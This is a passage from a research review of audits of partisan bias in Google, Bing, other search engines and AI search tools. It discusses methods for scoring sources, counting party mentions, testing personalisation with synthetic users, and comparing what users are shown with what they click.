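The team used neutral queries such as "elections president united states", Republican ones such as "donald trump" and "jd vance", and Democratic ones such as "kamala harris" and "tim walz". Twenty automated browsers in each location entered each query at the same time, which evens out random differences between result pages. The monthly searches came from three cities and the daily ones from six. The team collected 305,901 results, including about 115,000 from Google's news box and about 86,000 from its ordinary links.

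News outlets were the most common type of source. The team looked up each outlet's leaning on Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news organisations. Roughly half of the news sources leaned left, and 15% to 35% leaned right, depending on the query and the search engine. Fox News was the only right-leaning outlet among the ten most frequent.

The two audits classify outlets differently, so this apparent large change from the mostly centrist results of 2018 may reflect the scoring. Makhortykh and colleagues counted an outlet as left-leaning if its rating was anywhere to the left of "least biased", so a mildly left-of-centre newspaper counts the same as an extreme one. They class The New York Times as left-leaning, though its audience score of -0.26 would make it centrist in many other studies. To tell whether Google moved left between 2018 and 2024, an auditor would have to score both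 sets of pages in the same way.

The leaning of news sources also depended on the query. Republican queries raised the odds of a right-leaning news source by about half to two thirds in ordinary results on both engines, compared with neutral queries, and roughly tripled them in Google's news box. Democratic queries had a weaker effect. They made left-leaning sources more likely in ordinary results on both engines in the monthly searches, but only on Bing in the daily searches. The searcher's location made little difference, though the team warns that its locations included almost no battleground states.

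Google's news box was much less stable than the links below it. On 3 November, two days before the vote, the share of left-leaning sources was 13.5 percentage points higher for Democratic queries than for Republican ones. The next day, it was 17.8 points lower for Democratic queries. An auditor who collected pages on only one of those days could have mistaken that day's gap for a stable pattern.

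*Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found the opposite effect, with right-leaning queries bringing up more left-leaning sources than neutral or left-leaning queries did. One explanation it offers is that left-leaning outlets write more about their opponents than about their allies. The two findings may differ because searching for a politician's name is different from searching for a phrase that the politician's supporters would use. The audit also found more right-leaning sources on Bing and DuckDuckGo than on Google.

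Makhortykh and colleagues are cautious about Trump's complaint. They found that right-leaning outlets were less visible, which is consistent with part of it, but they did not analyse how the articles treated the candidates. They also suggest that search engines may have pushed some right-leaning outlets down as unreliable after controversies over their coverage of the 2020 election, which is plausible, but the audit could not test it.

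### Counting parties in Europe

Website scores work badly in countries with many parties, where a newspaper's readers may be spread across five or six of them. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) therefore counted how often results mentioned each political side. They audited Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and the chatbots ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot before the European Parliament election of June 2024 and the US presidential election that November.

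The European bots searched from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. Each was an automated Firefox browser that typed at a human pace and connected through a home internet address in the right country. The six queries, in English and in the local language, named no party or politician. They included "european parliament parties" and "who should I vote for european elections 2024?" Undecided voters might type these, though real voters would also type many other things.

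The team collected 4,358 first pages of search results, 1,455 of them for the European election, and 205 chatbot answers. Other figures in the paper conflict with these totals. The methods section gives 174 chatbot answers, and the American page counts for the four search engines add up to 3,359 instead of the remaining 2,903. The audit covers many places, but the searches took place on only three days (6 and 7 June and 1 November), so it can't show how results changed during a campaign.

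For each search result, GPT-4o picked out any politician, party or ideological label in the headline and web address. People then checked every European item. Names from the same political family in one headline, such as the German party AfD and one of its candidates, counted as a single mention. For chatbots, the team used the full text of the answer.

The researchers sorted the parties into five groups with the help of a survey of political scientists. The paper publishes the gap between each group's share of mentions and an even 20%, which gives these shares:

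| | Radical right | Mainstream right | Greens | Mainstream left | Radical left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 48% | 27% | 6% | 7% | 12% |
| Bing | 49% | 30% | 1% | 18% | 1% |
| DuckDuckGo | 57% | 26% | 4% | 11% | 3% |
| Yahoo | 63% | 24% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 33% | 29% | 19% | 14% | 4% |
| Copilot | 23% | 28% | 26% | 20% | 3% |

The radical right received about half of the mentions or more on all four search engines. An even split is a crude standard, but the radical right's share on Google was also higher than its share in polls, previous election results and news coverage.

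Most results mentioned no party, because they led to general pages such as the European Union's election site. Only 7% of Bing's results mentioned one. Bing's 328 European pages had eight results each, so its row in the table is based on about 180 results. Some of those are copies, because several bots ran each query at the same time. Damião and colleagues allowed for this by averaging over the copies and giving each query equal weight. The radical right's share was then 45% on Google and Bing, 59% on DuckDuckGo and 60% on Yahoo, so repeated headlines do not explain the result.

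The grouping of parties affected the results more. The "radical right" group includes Law and Justice, which governed Poland until 2023 and which the political scientists classed as conservative. An auditor who put it with the mainstream right would get different results for Poland. But the radical right also led in the other countries, except on Google in Germany and Austria, so this decision can't explain the whole European pattern.

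Most mentions of the radical right came from news stories, especially on Google. But the query "european parliament parties" sometimes returned the Wikipedia page of Identity and Democracy, a far-right group in the Parliament. It also sometimes returned pages about mainstream groups, but never one about a left-leaning group.

The researchers don't know why. People may search for far-right parties or click on their pages more often, and those parties may be better at designing pages that rank well. The researchers also mention deliberate changes to the algorithm as a possibility, but have no evidence for it. The popularity explanation is hard to test from outside because high-ranking pages get more clicks, which may in turn raise their ranking.

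The chatbots mentioned the radical right less than the search engines did and the Greens much more. ChatGPT's excess of radical-right mentions was significant when the team pooled all mentions, but not when it weighted each query equally. Copilot, which could search the web, came close to an even split, except that it mentioned the radical left less often.

These chatbot figures should be read more cautiously than the search results. Only 128 answers concern Europe, and the paper's appendix dates the automated ChatGPT answers to 2 June 2025, almost a year after the election. The model is also listed as GPT-3.5 in the appendix but GPT-4o in the main text. These may be misprints, but if the date is right, more than half of the European chatbot answers do not show what a voter could have read before the election.

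The chatbots also refused some of the European questions. One table lists Copilot's overall refusal rate as 20%, but another lists rates of 25% to 50% for the individual countries, so at least one must be wrong. ChatGPT refused some questions when researchers typed them into the website but none when a program sent them through the developer interface. An audit that uses only the developer interface can therefore miss refusals that ordinary users would see.

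### Issues in the American results

In the United States, the same method found little difference between the parties. Google's mentions were 49% Democratic and 51% Republican. DuckDuckGo had the least even split, with 45% Democratic and 55% Republican. The bots searched from seven counties that leaned Republican and eight that leaned Democratic, but the county's politics made no notable difference. Coverage of a two-party race usually names both sides, so Damião and colleagues also counted issues.

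They assigned each issue to a party with two surveys from the autumn of 2024. If R is the share of Republican voters who chose an issue as important and D is the share of Democratic voters who did, the issue's leaning is

L = R - D

When an issue appeared in both surveys, they averaged the two values. They then divided the issues into five classes, from much more important to Republicans to much more important to Democrats. For queries such as "most important issues US elections 2024", the shares of mentions were:

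| | Much more Republican | Slightly more Republican | Neutral | Slightly more Democratic | Much more Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5% | 83% | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| Bing | 9% | 29% | 12% | 44% | 6% |
| DuckDuckGo | 21% | 29% | 10% | 35% | 6% |
| Yahoo | 17% | 28% | 10% | 38% | 8% |
| ChatGPT | 11% | 28% | 22% | 34% | 5% |

Google stands out at 83%, which the paper reports as evidence that it "strongly favored" topics that matter more to Republicans. But these topics, which include the economy, matter only slightly more to Republicans. If 90% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats called the economy important, for example, its L would be 0.2 and every mention would count towards the Republican side, although most Democrats would also want to read about it.

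Without the economy, Google's Republican share fell to 62%, which is still a majority, so the economy explains only part of the lean. Weighting each query equally also reduced the "slightly more Republican" class from 83% to 72% and raised the share of issues much more important to Democrats from 7% to 26%. A few queries with many similar results must have contributed a lot to the original figure.

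The classes are also less reliable than they seem. One survey let people choose several issues, while the other allowed only one. The gap between the parties on an issue can be much larger when voters can choose every issue they care about, so an issue's class can depend on which survey it came from.

The chatbots were more balanced than Google. ChatGPT mentioned slightly Democratic issues a little more often than slightly Republican ones, but strongly Republican issues about twice as often as strongly Democratic ones. Copilot's answers resembled Bing's results. Neither chatbot often named a party or politician in the 77 American answers, and neither refused a question.

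### Why mentions and websites can disagree

In the autumn of 2024, one audit found that Google's news sources leaned left, and another found that the issues in Google's results leaned Republican. Both can be right, because an article about the economy in a left-leaning newspaper counts as left by its source and Republican by its subject.

Source scores and mention counts can also disagree about parties. Suppose a European results page has eight links: four articles in left-leaning newspapers about an investigation into a far-right candidate, three official voting guides, and the website of a socialist party. An auditor who scores the sources will find that the page leans left, while one who counts mentions will find that four out of five are of the far right. Those four mentions are probably unfavourable to the candidate, because they come from coverage of the investigation.

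Damião and colleagues did not measure the tone of the mentions and acknowledge that many may be negative or come from left-leaning sources. They argue that visibility still matters, citing research in which attention to a party or its issues affected votes regardless of tone. If so, even hostile coverage could help a small party that voters would otherwise forget.

With counting, the auditor needs only a list of parties and their positions, not a rating for every newspaper in every country. That makes Ireland and Poland easier to compare than they would be using American audience scores.

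### Answers written by AI

Audits of search tools that write answers have mostly scored the websites the tools cite. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations in answers by models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers came from the AI Search Arena, a platform where people ask a question, see answers from two models and choose the better one. The questions date from March to May 2025. People asked them for their own reasons, which is an advantage over using a list written by an auditor. About 9% of the citations led to news sites.

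Yang scored these sites with a newer, larger set of audience scores, based on more than 1.5 million Twitter users with known voter registrations. Yang counted sites scoring below -0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning. At these cut-offs, supporters of one party are about twice as likely to share a site as supporters of the other.

| Provider | Left-leaning news citations | Right-leaning news citations |
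|---|---|---|
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% |

The rest of the scored citations went to sites in the centre, a wide band that includes The New York Times. OpenAI's models relied heavily on news agencies, with Reuters receiving 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. All providers rarely cited right-leaning sites. The cut-offs are unlikely to explain this, because they are the same distance from zero on both sides.

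The left-leaning figures are less certain. The most cited "left-leaning" outlets include El País, Le Monde, the Russian business site RBC and the Chinese portal Sina. They count as left-leaning because the Americans who share them tend to be Democrats, which doesn't show where they stand in their own countries' politics. Yang still found many more left-leaning than right-leaning citations when analyzing only English-language questions, with controls for topic and country. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an English answer can cite a foreign newspaper.

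Most of the questions had nothing to do with politics, so the figures don't show what a voter would get before an election. There is a little evidence from the 2026 midterms. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a study of how to audit AI agents, used articles that AI systems had cited in September when answering election questions. The design required equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles by AllSides' ratings. For three questions, the systems had cited too few right-leaning articles, so the researcher had to look for more elsewhere.

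AI search doesn't lean left everywhere. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) audited an Icelandic system and found that 57% of the citations that could be matched went to outlets with right-leaning audiences, while the population overall was close to the centre. It scored outlets using a nationally representative survey of what Icelanders read and how they vote or see themselves politically, which is a better basis than the habits of people who post links. Yang describes a comparison in which Jaidka and Furniturewala sent more than 80,000 queries about 11 countries to an AI search tool and to Google News, and found that the AI tool's sources were slightly less left-leaning than those of Google News.

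Publishers also affect what an AI system can cite. *Synthetic Sources* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research that found reputable news sites are more likely than sites that spread misinformation to block AI companies' crawlers. If one political side's outlets blocked the crawlers more often, citations would shift towards the other side even if the system selected sources without regard to politics.

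Allaham and Diakopoulos tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with 712 questions, 257 of them about politics. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. Such a page may not be linked to a politician, editor or regular audience, so the usual methods for scoring a source have little evidence to use.

Google's AI Overviews are harder to audit for partisanship because they appear less often for political searches. Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending queries into Google in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries but only 7.5% of those about politics, so 40 days of crawling yielded just 162 political AI Overviews. Whether the query was a question mattered even more. Across all subjects, questions produced an AI Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other queries. An audit that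 searches for politicians' names will therefore collect few AI Overviews, even though voters who ask Google full questions may see them often.

Nearly 30% of the domains that AI Overviews cited did not appear in the first page of results for the same query, so scoring the ordinary links is a poor substitute for scoring the citations. The citations are also hard to score, because the four most cited sites were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram, which host material from all political sides.

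Even good scores for every cited page would not be enough to determine the slant of the answer. An ordinary snippet can be compared with its single source page, but the average AI Overview cites about eight pages. Suppose an answer cites three pages with text scores of -0.6, 0 and 0.6. Their average is 0, but if the model took all its political sentences from the first page, the answer leans left.

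An auditor could split the answer into separate claims, find the page that supports each one and compare the wording. To check accuracy, Xu and colleagues did the first two steps with a language model, which they tested against human judgements. Comparing partisan language would be a natural next step, but there would still be no obvious baseline for sentences that combine information from several pages.

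### What crawlers cannot collect

A crawler collects the results for queries the auditor has chosen. Mustafaraj, Lurie and Devine (2020), in *The Case for Voter-Centered Audits of Search Engines*, argue that audits of political bias have mostly tested whether search engines treat candidates fairly, and that auditors should start from what voters need to know. Their evidence includes a survey of eligible voters about the information they wanted before the 2018 elections. A voter looking for a polling place or a local candidate's views on schools may never enter any of the queries in a typical audit.

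Questions from the AI Search Arena are closer to real use, but people who volunteer to compare chatbots are an unusual group. Trending queries have a different bias, as just over half of those Xu and colleagues collected were about sport.

Crawlers also can't record what people click. If a page has nine mainstream links and one from a partisan site, the partisan link is 10% of the results, but it may get most of the clicks from people who already like that site. Auditors start most crawlers with a clean browser and no account to keep one search from affecting the next, so the crawlers miss whatever Google changes for a person who has been logged in for years.

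Search engines make their results difficult to collect. Xu and colleagues ran into CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from programs, and retried a blocked search up to 20 times. Google also keeps changing the code of its results page, so they had to find AI Overviews by the icon beside the label. Damião and colleagues lost some of their bots to blocking and connection problems, and ran fewer searches at once in the United States to avoid losing more.

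These obstacles can affect the makeup of the sample as well as its size. Damião and colleagues' main supplier of home internet addresses had little coverage in Republican-leaning counties. They therefore added a second supplier but did not use it for Yahoo, so their American Yahoo results probably come disproportionately from Democratic areas. Location made little difference on the other search engines, so this may not matter much, but in another audit it could.

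Access to a search engine's own records would solve several of these problems because they include real queries and clicks. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections, and its Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study such risks. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. The data could help researchers investigate why far-right parties were so prominent in European results, but the Act covers risks within the EU, so it is much less useful for auditing how Google treats Democrats and Republicans.

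## Whether results differ from one user to another

A crawler with a clean browser and no account records the results a search engine shows to an unknown user. Real users have browsing histories and locations, and they choose their own search terms. Any of these could give a Democrat different results from a Republican. Results could also differ by chance, so an auditor has to measure random variation first.

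### Identical users, different results

Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa (2021), in *The Matter of Chance*, removed almost every difference between users. On 26 February 2020, during the US presidential primaries, they ran 200 automated browsers in a data centre in Frankfurt, on machines with the same hardware and software. They assigned just over 30 browsers to each of six search engines, including Google and Bing. All the browsers entered "us elections", "donald trump", "joe biden" and "bernie sanders" at the same times, collected at least the top 50 results, and erased their history after each search. Users of the same engine differed only in their browser, half using Chrome and half Firefox, and in the internet address of their machine.

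Copies that used the same engine still got different results. Urman and colleagues attribute this to the engines' constant updates and built-in randomisation. If so, whether a searcher sees a particular page depends partly on chance.

An auditor who ignores chance differences between results pages will overstate personalisation. Many audits compare pages with the Jaccard index, which is the number of links two pages share divided by the number of distinct links across both. Suppose each page has ten links, and the pages of two identical users typically share eight. Their index is 8/12, or 0.67. If a Democrat's page and a Republican's page share only six links, their index is 6/14, or 0.43. Personalisation may explain the drop from 0.67 to 0.43, but not the drop from 1 to 0.67, which chance produces even between identical users.

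Urman and colleagues found that earlier audits had largely overlooked random variation in search results. One from 2013 did add a control user, but they doubt that one is enough. The 2017 browser-extension audit ran its searches simultaneously, which rules out changes over time but not random differences between the normal and incognito windows. Running many copies of every user is more thorough. For a Swiss audit described in *Does Bias Get Too Personal?*, Makhortykh, Jumle and colleagues planned 20 identical agents for each of 60 invented searchers, so that they could compare the variation between searchers with the variation among identical copies.

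Random variation in search results distorts measures of partisan lean less than measures of similarity. A random swap of links always makes two matching pages less alike, but it shifts the lean left about as often as right, so the errors mostly cancel over thousands of searches. An audit can therefore find that results vary a lot from user to user but hardly at all by party.

### Synthetic partisans in 25 cities

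In *Web Search Personalization during the US 2020 Election*, Matter and Hodler (2025) separated the effect of users' location from the effect of their browsing history. They created 150 synthetic users: 50 with Democratic browsing habits, 50 with Republican habits and 50 with no partisan habits. Two of each kind searched from each of 25 American cities, through home internet addresses, from late October 2020 to early February 2021. None logged in to an account, but each had a unique combination of device settings that Google could use to recognise it from day to day.

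Matter and Hodler used more than 140 million tweets from the 2018 midterm campaign to pick the 100 websites most characteristic of each party's supporters. They assigned each partisan user ten of its party's sites. According to *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections*, an early version of the study, each user visited three to five of them a day. It also searched for the names of those sites, ten partisan hashtags, and ten terms derived from the language of its party in Congress. The users mixed this with ordinary activity, such as visiting popular sites and searching for unit conversions.

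Each day, all 150 users also entered the same election queries, which Matter and Hodler chose from Google's lists of trending searches. These included "illegal ballots" after the vote and "national guard in capitol" after the Capitol riot. The comparison used only the results of these shared queries.

Random assignment allows a causal claim. Among real people, Republicans differ from Democrats in age, where they live and what they type, so any of these could cause a difference in their results. Matter and Hodler randomly assigned device settings, political habits and cities, so users with Republican habits differed from users with Democratic habits in other respects only by chance. A consistent gap between their results would therefore have to come from their browsing and searching.

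To score a page, Matter and Hodler gave each website the average of five existing ideology indices, on a scale from -100 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative). These included the Twitter and Facebook scores, human ratings and a survey of which outlets people trust. In the early version, a site missing from an index counted as zero on that index, which pulls little-known sites towards the centre. If π is a site's score and d its position on the page, the page's score is

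Page score = Σ(π × w) / Σw, where w = 0.1 × 0.9^(d-1)

Each result counts 90% as much as the one above it. The researchers chose this rate to fit data on how often people click. On a page of eight results, the first gets 18% of the weight and the last gets 8%. The rank-weighted average used by Kulshrestha and colleagues would give the first result 34% and the last 2%, so that average depends much more on which site comes first.

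The results appear in Matter and Hodler's appendix. A positive number in this table means that the Republican cities or users got more conservative results than the Democratic ones:

| Websites scored | Republican cities compared with Democratic cities | Republican users compared with Democratic users |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| All news | 1.77 | 0.31 |
| Local news | 4.31 | 0.09 |
| National news | 0.59 | 0.27 |

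The differences between cities were statistically significant except for national news, but no difference between Republican and Democratic users was significant. Individual outlets also appeared about equally often for both groups of users. In election results, The New York Times appeared 5,406 times for Democratic users and 5,608 times for Republican users, and Fox News appeared 523 and 544 times, respectively.

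Even the effect of location is small on a scale that runs from -100 to 100. A difference of 0.96 is about what you would get by replacing a neutral site at the bottom of an eight-link page with one that scores 11. Location has a larger, though still modest, effect on local news. The researchers' estimate for each percentage point of Republican vote implies that the local news Google showed in Colorado Springs, where 60% voted Republican in 2016, would be about 5 points more conservative than in San Francisco, where 13% did.

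The evidence for the location effect is also weaker than the main analysis suggests. Matter and Hodler repeated the analysis with each search treated separately, allowing for the tendency of users who enter the same query to get related results. The differences between cities stayed nearly as large, at 0.87 for all sites and 3.72 for local news, but were no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

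These findings don't show whether Google's results lean left or right overall. The same pages averaged -16 on one of the five indices and -60 on another. Comparing users avoids this problem because a misplaced zero point shifts everyone's score together, but it can't detect a lean shared by everyone's results.

### Why reading partisan sites made so little difference

Google responded to the synthetic users' past visits even though none of them had logged in, which is evidence that it recognised them. After more than 150 visits to the partisan and popular sites it had been given, a synthetic user saw about half a site more from that list in its election results than after 50 or fewer visits. The average was about two.

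The sites that gained from past visits were mostly popular ones. Among the familiar sites that appeared most often, Wikipedia and The Washington Post gained the most, and Fox News gained little. According to the early version of the study, partisan sites, especially those on the right, were so much less popular that a modest boost could not lift them onto the first page. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reading fringe sites does not fill a person's election results with similar sites, but it is weaker evidence about people whose partisan reading comes from a large outlet that already ranks well.

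Partisan browsing habits had one small, unexpected effect. Both partisan groups got slightly more liberal national news than the non-partisan users, by 0.70 points for Democratic users and 0.43 for Republican ones. This doesn't look like a filter bubble, which would have moved the Republican users' results to the right. Matter and Hodler's published abstract reports "only limited evidence" of segregation by browsing habits, whereas their March 2024 working paper reported none.

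Location mattered much more for which sites a user saw. After adjustment for how many users saw a site overall, a user was 89 percentage points more likely to see it if all five other users in their city did than if none did. One would expect this if Google were showing people their local newspapers and television stations.

The location effect is causal in a limited sense. Matter and Hodler assigned users to cities at random, so the differences in results can be attributed to location. But they could not assign voters to cities, so the cities' partisanship may not be the cause. Republican cities may also differ from Democratic ones in size, region and the health of their local press. And because a local newspaper's score partly reflects its readers' politics, Google can produce this whole pattern just by ranking nearby news higher.

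The choice of cities probably also narrowed the contrast. The Republican vote was 54% to 60% in the cities classed as Republican and 13% to 33% in those classed as Democratic. No searches came from a rural county where four in five people vote Republican. The difference might be larger there, or smaller if the county no longer has a newspaper for Google to show.

### A different answer from Google News

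A smaller experiment had found the partisan effect missing here. In *Measuring Political Personalization of Google News Search*, Le and colleagues (2019) used pairs of fresh browser profiles to visit web pages from opposing sides of political debate, then entered identical queries in Google News from each profile. The results differed significantly and tended to match the politics implied by the browsing.

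One likely reason the studies disagree is that they tested different products. Google News shows only news, so many outlets compete for every place on the page. Ordinary results for an election query also include Wikipedia and government sites, which leaves fewer places for results chosen to match a reader's preferences. In the early version of Matter and Hodler's study, past visits had a stronger effect in the "top stories" news box than among the ordinary links, which offers some support for this explanation.

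The profiles also differed. Le and colleagues used fresh profiles that had visited pages from one side shortly before searching, so Google had little other information about them. Matter and Hodler's users spent months visiting a mix of partisan sites, shopping sites, reference works and mainstream news, which is closer to how people behave but gives a weaker political signal. An engine that adapts to recent, one-sided reading could produce both results. Google could also have changed its algorithm between the two experiments. Testing the same profiles on both products on the same day would separate these explanations and would be fairly cheap.

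Differences between users may also depend on the topic. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025) examined DuckDuckGo, Google and Yahoo results for queries about the Israel-Palestine conflict. It found significant differences by location and browsing preferences, and more of these differences than for unrelated queries. Findings from American elections therefore may not apply to every contentious subject. But tailored results need not be partisan, so this doesn't contradict the small differences in lean that Matter and Hodler found.

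### The words people type

An audit in which every user enters the same query can isolate personalisation, but it leaves out the most direct way people influence their results, which is by choosing what to search for. For *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, Trielli and Diakopoulos surveyed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in California, Ohio and Texas two weeks before the election. They gave each respondent the name of one Senate candidate from their state and asked for five searches they would use to find information about that person.

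The researchers excluded moderates and people who hadn't thought much about their politics, which left 1,045 respondents. Liberals outnumbered conservatives, so the researchers randomly discarded responses until the two groups were equal within each state. They then merged queries that differed only in misspellings or word order, which left 1,878 distinct queries. On the day before the election, they entered these into Google from a browser in Ohio with no history, so only the query varied.

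The websites in the results were strongly correlated despite the differences between liberals' and conservatives' searches, which Trielli and Diakopoulos call a "mainstreaming effect".

The survey made agreement more likely, however, by choosing whom people searched for. Almost any search containing Ted Cruz's name will probably bring up his official pages, his Wikipedia entry and recent coverage by large outlets. A liberal and a conservative choosing for themselves might look up different politicians, and the 2024 audit by Makhortykh and colleagues found that the choice of candidate affected which news sources appeared. People may also report tidier queries in a survey than they type at home.

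A person's politics can have more influence on searches about issues. In *Searching differently?* (2022), van Hoof, Meppelink and colleagues used a survey of 1,994 people in the Netherlands to study how political attitudes affect the wording of these queries. *It matters how you google it?* (2024) built on research linking searches about immigration and climate to people's politics, using synthetic users to vary both the query and the search history on Google. Different queries led to substantially different sources, but different histories did not.

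The two experiments on wording are compatible if the subject of the search limits how much wording can change the results. Two people who want to know about Ted Cruz are looking for much the same information, but someone who types "refugee rights" and someone who types "cost of illegal immigration" are not, so the same ten links would fail to answer at least one of their queries. Ekström, Madison and colleagues also test whether filter bubbles come from the choice of query rather than from personalisation.

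It is hard to judge the search engine when conservative queries return conservative sites, because it may simply be finding pages that match the words, as it is designed to do. But the searcher still gets one-sided results, as they would if Google had selected results by party registration. An audit that uses the same queries for every user will miss this effect and will tend to understate how much the results of real Democrats and Republicans differ.

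### What Google showed and what people chose

In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Nature, 2023), Robertson and colleagues recorded real searches in people's own words. During the 2018 and 2020 election cycles, they surveyed volunteers and asked them to install a browser extension. They obtained browsing records from 1,021 people, 333 in 2018 and 688 in 2020. For 735 of these people, the extension also saved the Google results pages they were shown, almost 333,000 in all.

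The study distinguishes three things. Exposure means the links that Google showed a person. Follows are the links that the person went on to open from Google. Engagement covers all the web addresses that the person visited, whether or not they came from a search. For each, Robertson and colleagues scored the news sites with the Twitter audience scores and compared people who called themselves strong Republicans with those who called themselves strong Democrats. The gap between the two groups' averages was:

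| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: links Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Follows: links opened from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Engagement: all browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In both years the gap was smallest in what Google showed and largest in what people read. All of the gaps are modest compared with the distance of 0.87 between The New York Times and Fox News. Even in 2018, the average strong Republican's news reading was only about a quarter of that distance to the right of the average strong Democrat's.

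The comparison between exposure and follows is the most useful for judging Google, because engagement includes visits that Google's ranking did not influence, such as those that began with a bookmark, a typed address or a link on social media. Even without those visits, the gap in follows in 2020 was more than twice the gap in exposure, so people were choosing from the results in line with their politics.

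The 2018 figures are harder to compare because they cover different periods. Robertson and colleagues took follows from Google's log of each person's activity, which included searches made before the extension was installed, but the saved results pages began only with installation. Some of the difference could therefore come from a change in the news or in people's interests. The 2020 figures are more trustworthy because a new tool recorded follows over the same period as the results pages.

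The researchers also adjusted for age and other characteristics, and for the content of people's searches, which they measured by placing the words of each query on a few scales according to which words tended to occur together. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis included the queries. The difference can therefore be explained without personalisation by party.

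The differences in which results people followed were more persistent. With the same adjustments, strong Republicans opened news sites that scored 0.09 further right than those independents opened in 2018, and 0.06 further right in 2020. Strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents. One possible reason is that Google's results consist largely of mainstream outlets with slightly Democratic audiences, so a Democrat who clicks near the top gets agreeable news without looking for it, while a Republican has to be more selective to find it.

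Sites that journalists or researchers had rated unreliable were rare in the results. In 2020, they appeared on 0.7% of the average participant's results pages, and 7% of participants made 90% of the visits to these sites from Google. Strong Republicans were more likely than strong Democrats to open such sites, but Google did not show the sites to them more often.

Age had a more persistent effect. In both years, participants aged 65 and over saw more right-leaning news on Google than those under 25, and in 2020 the difference remained after the adjustment for queries. In Scientific American's *People, Not Google’s Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan ‘Bubbles’ Online*, an outside researcher, Shmargad, suggested that the algorithm might be biased across age groups even if it isn't across parties. Google told the magazine that it does not design Search to infer sensitive traits such as political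 affiliation. Both could be right, since a ranking that uses location or past visits can treat groups differently without identifying them. Older people may also phrase their searches in ways that the few scales for query wording did not capture.

### Volunteers and website scores

People who let researchers record their browsing may not be typical. Those who distrust universities or technology companies are less likely to take part, and in the United States such distrust is related to politics. The 2018 survey deliberately oversampled strong partisans, which helps when comparing the parties but makes the overall averages less representative. The extension worked only in Chrome and Firefox on computers, so the study missed searches on phones, where location might matter more. Participants also made between a quarter and a third of their web searches on engines other than Google.

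Volunteers who know someone is watching may avoid embarrassing sites. If they did, their follows and engagement would look more moderate than usual, and the true gap between what Google shows and what people choose would be larger than the study found. Selection could skew the results in either direction, because people with the most extreme habits may be especially reluctant or especially eager to join.

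Matter and Hodler scored whole websites, as did Robertson and colleagues. Both teams could therefore detect whether Google shows each party's supporters different outlets, but not whether it shows them different articles from the same outlet.

Site scores also don't account for snippets, which vary with the query. The extension saved the code of each results page, not just the links, so the snippets could be scored with a partisan lexicon. This would show whether strong Democrats and strong Republicans see different wording even when they see the same sites.

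## Human ratings and experiments on readers

Scoring snippets with a lexicon can show that two groups of people see different wording, but not whether either group notices the slant or changes its mind because of it. That requires studying readers, which researchers have mostly done separately from audits. Bandy, for example, excluded nine papers on how people experience or perceive algorithms from a review of audits because those papers were about human behaviour.

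### What readers can add to a word list

Readers can usually tell whether a writer is endorsing a phrase or denying, quoting or mocking it. A lexicon doesn't distinguish these uses, so it scores "There is no death tax" as Republican. Readers can also identify a text's stance, meaning whether it supports or opposes a proposal, and notice loaded wording that belongs to neither party's vocabulary.

No one appears to have shown people the snippets from the 2019 audit and compared their judgements with the text scores, so it is unknown whether readers would find a snippet that counts as amplified more partisan than the page it summarises. The studies that used human raters asked them about whole articles or whole results pages.

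### Stance and ideology

For *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results* (2021), Gezici, Lipani and colleagues took 57 yes-or-no questions from ProCon.org, a nonprofit website that sets out the arguments on contested subjects. They entered each into the news versions of Google and Bing and collected the top ten articles. Three American workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether each article supported the proposition, opposed it, was neutral or was irrelevant. The researchers rejected careless work by checking it against a random set of articles they had labelled themselves.

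Two workers labeling the same article chose the same label only half the time. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.35. An earlier study found a kappa of 0.385 among experts on a similar task, so the low agreement seems to be due more to the task than to the workers.

To score a page, Gezici and colleagues subtracted the number of opposing articles from the number of supporting ones and divided by ten. A page with five supporting articles and three opposing ones scores 0.2. That score is a liberal lean on "Should Abortion Be Legal?" but a conservative lean on keeping the US embargo against Cuba. For each question, the researchers therefore also collected five judgements of which side would answer yes, and used the majority view to convert stance into ideology. They dropped questions that belonged to neither side, which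 appears to leave 38.

The average stance scores of the two engines were 0.03 and 0.02, neither significantly different from zero. Their average ideological scores were 0.14 and 0.13 towards liberals, both significant. That is a little over one extra liberal article on a page of ten. An auditor who measured only stance would have missed this lean, because the pages' support for some liberal proposals and opposition to some conservative ones cancelled out in the stance score.

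The benchmark was an equal number of articles on each side, which suits some of the 57 questions better than others. One question asks whether human activity is primarily responsible for climate change. The workers surely decided that liberals would say yes, so an article that simply reports the scientific answer would count as liberal.

### Ratings of whole results pages

In *The search query filter bubble* (Ekström, Madison and colleagues, 2023), Swedish speakers rated both search queries and the results they returned. Sixteen people rated 80 queries on eight topics from 1 (left-wing) to 7 (right-wing), and the researchers kept 48 that covered the range. "Immigration a gain" averaged 2.5 and "immigration repatriation" 6.1. Another 54 people, averaging 23 years old, then picked the query they would normally use on each topic. On every topic except Islam, people further to the right picked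 queries that were significantly more right-leaning, though at least two participants said they might not have used any of the options.

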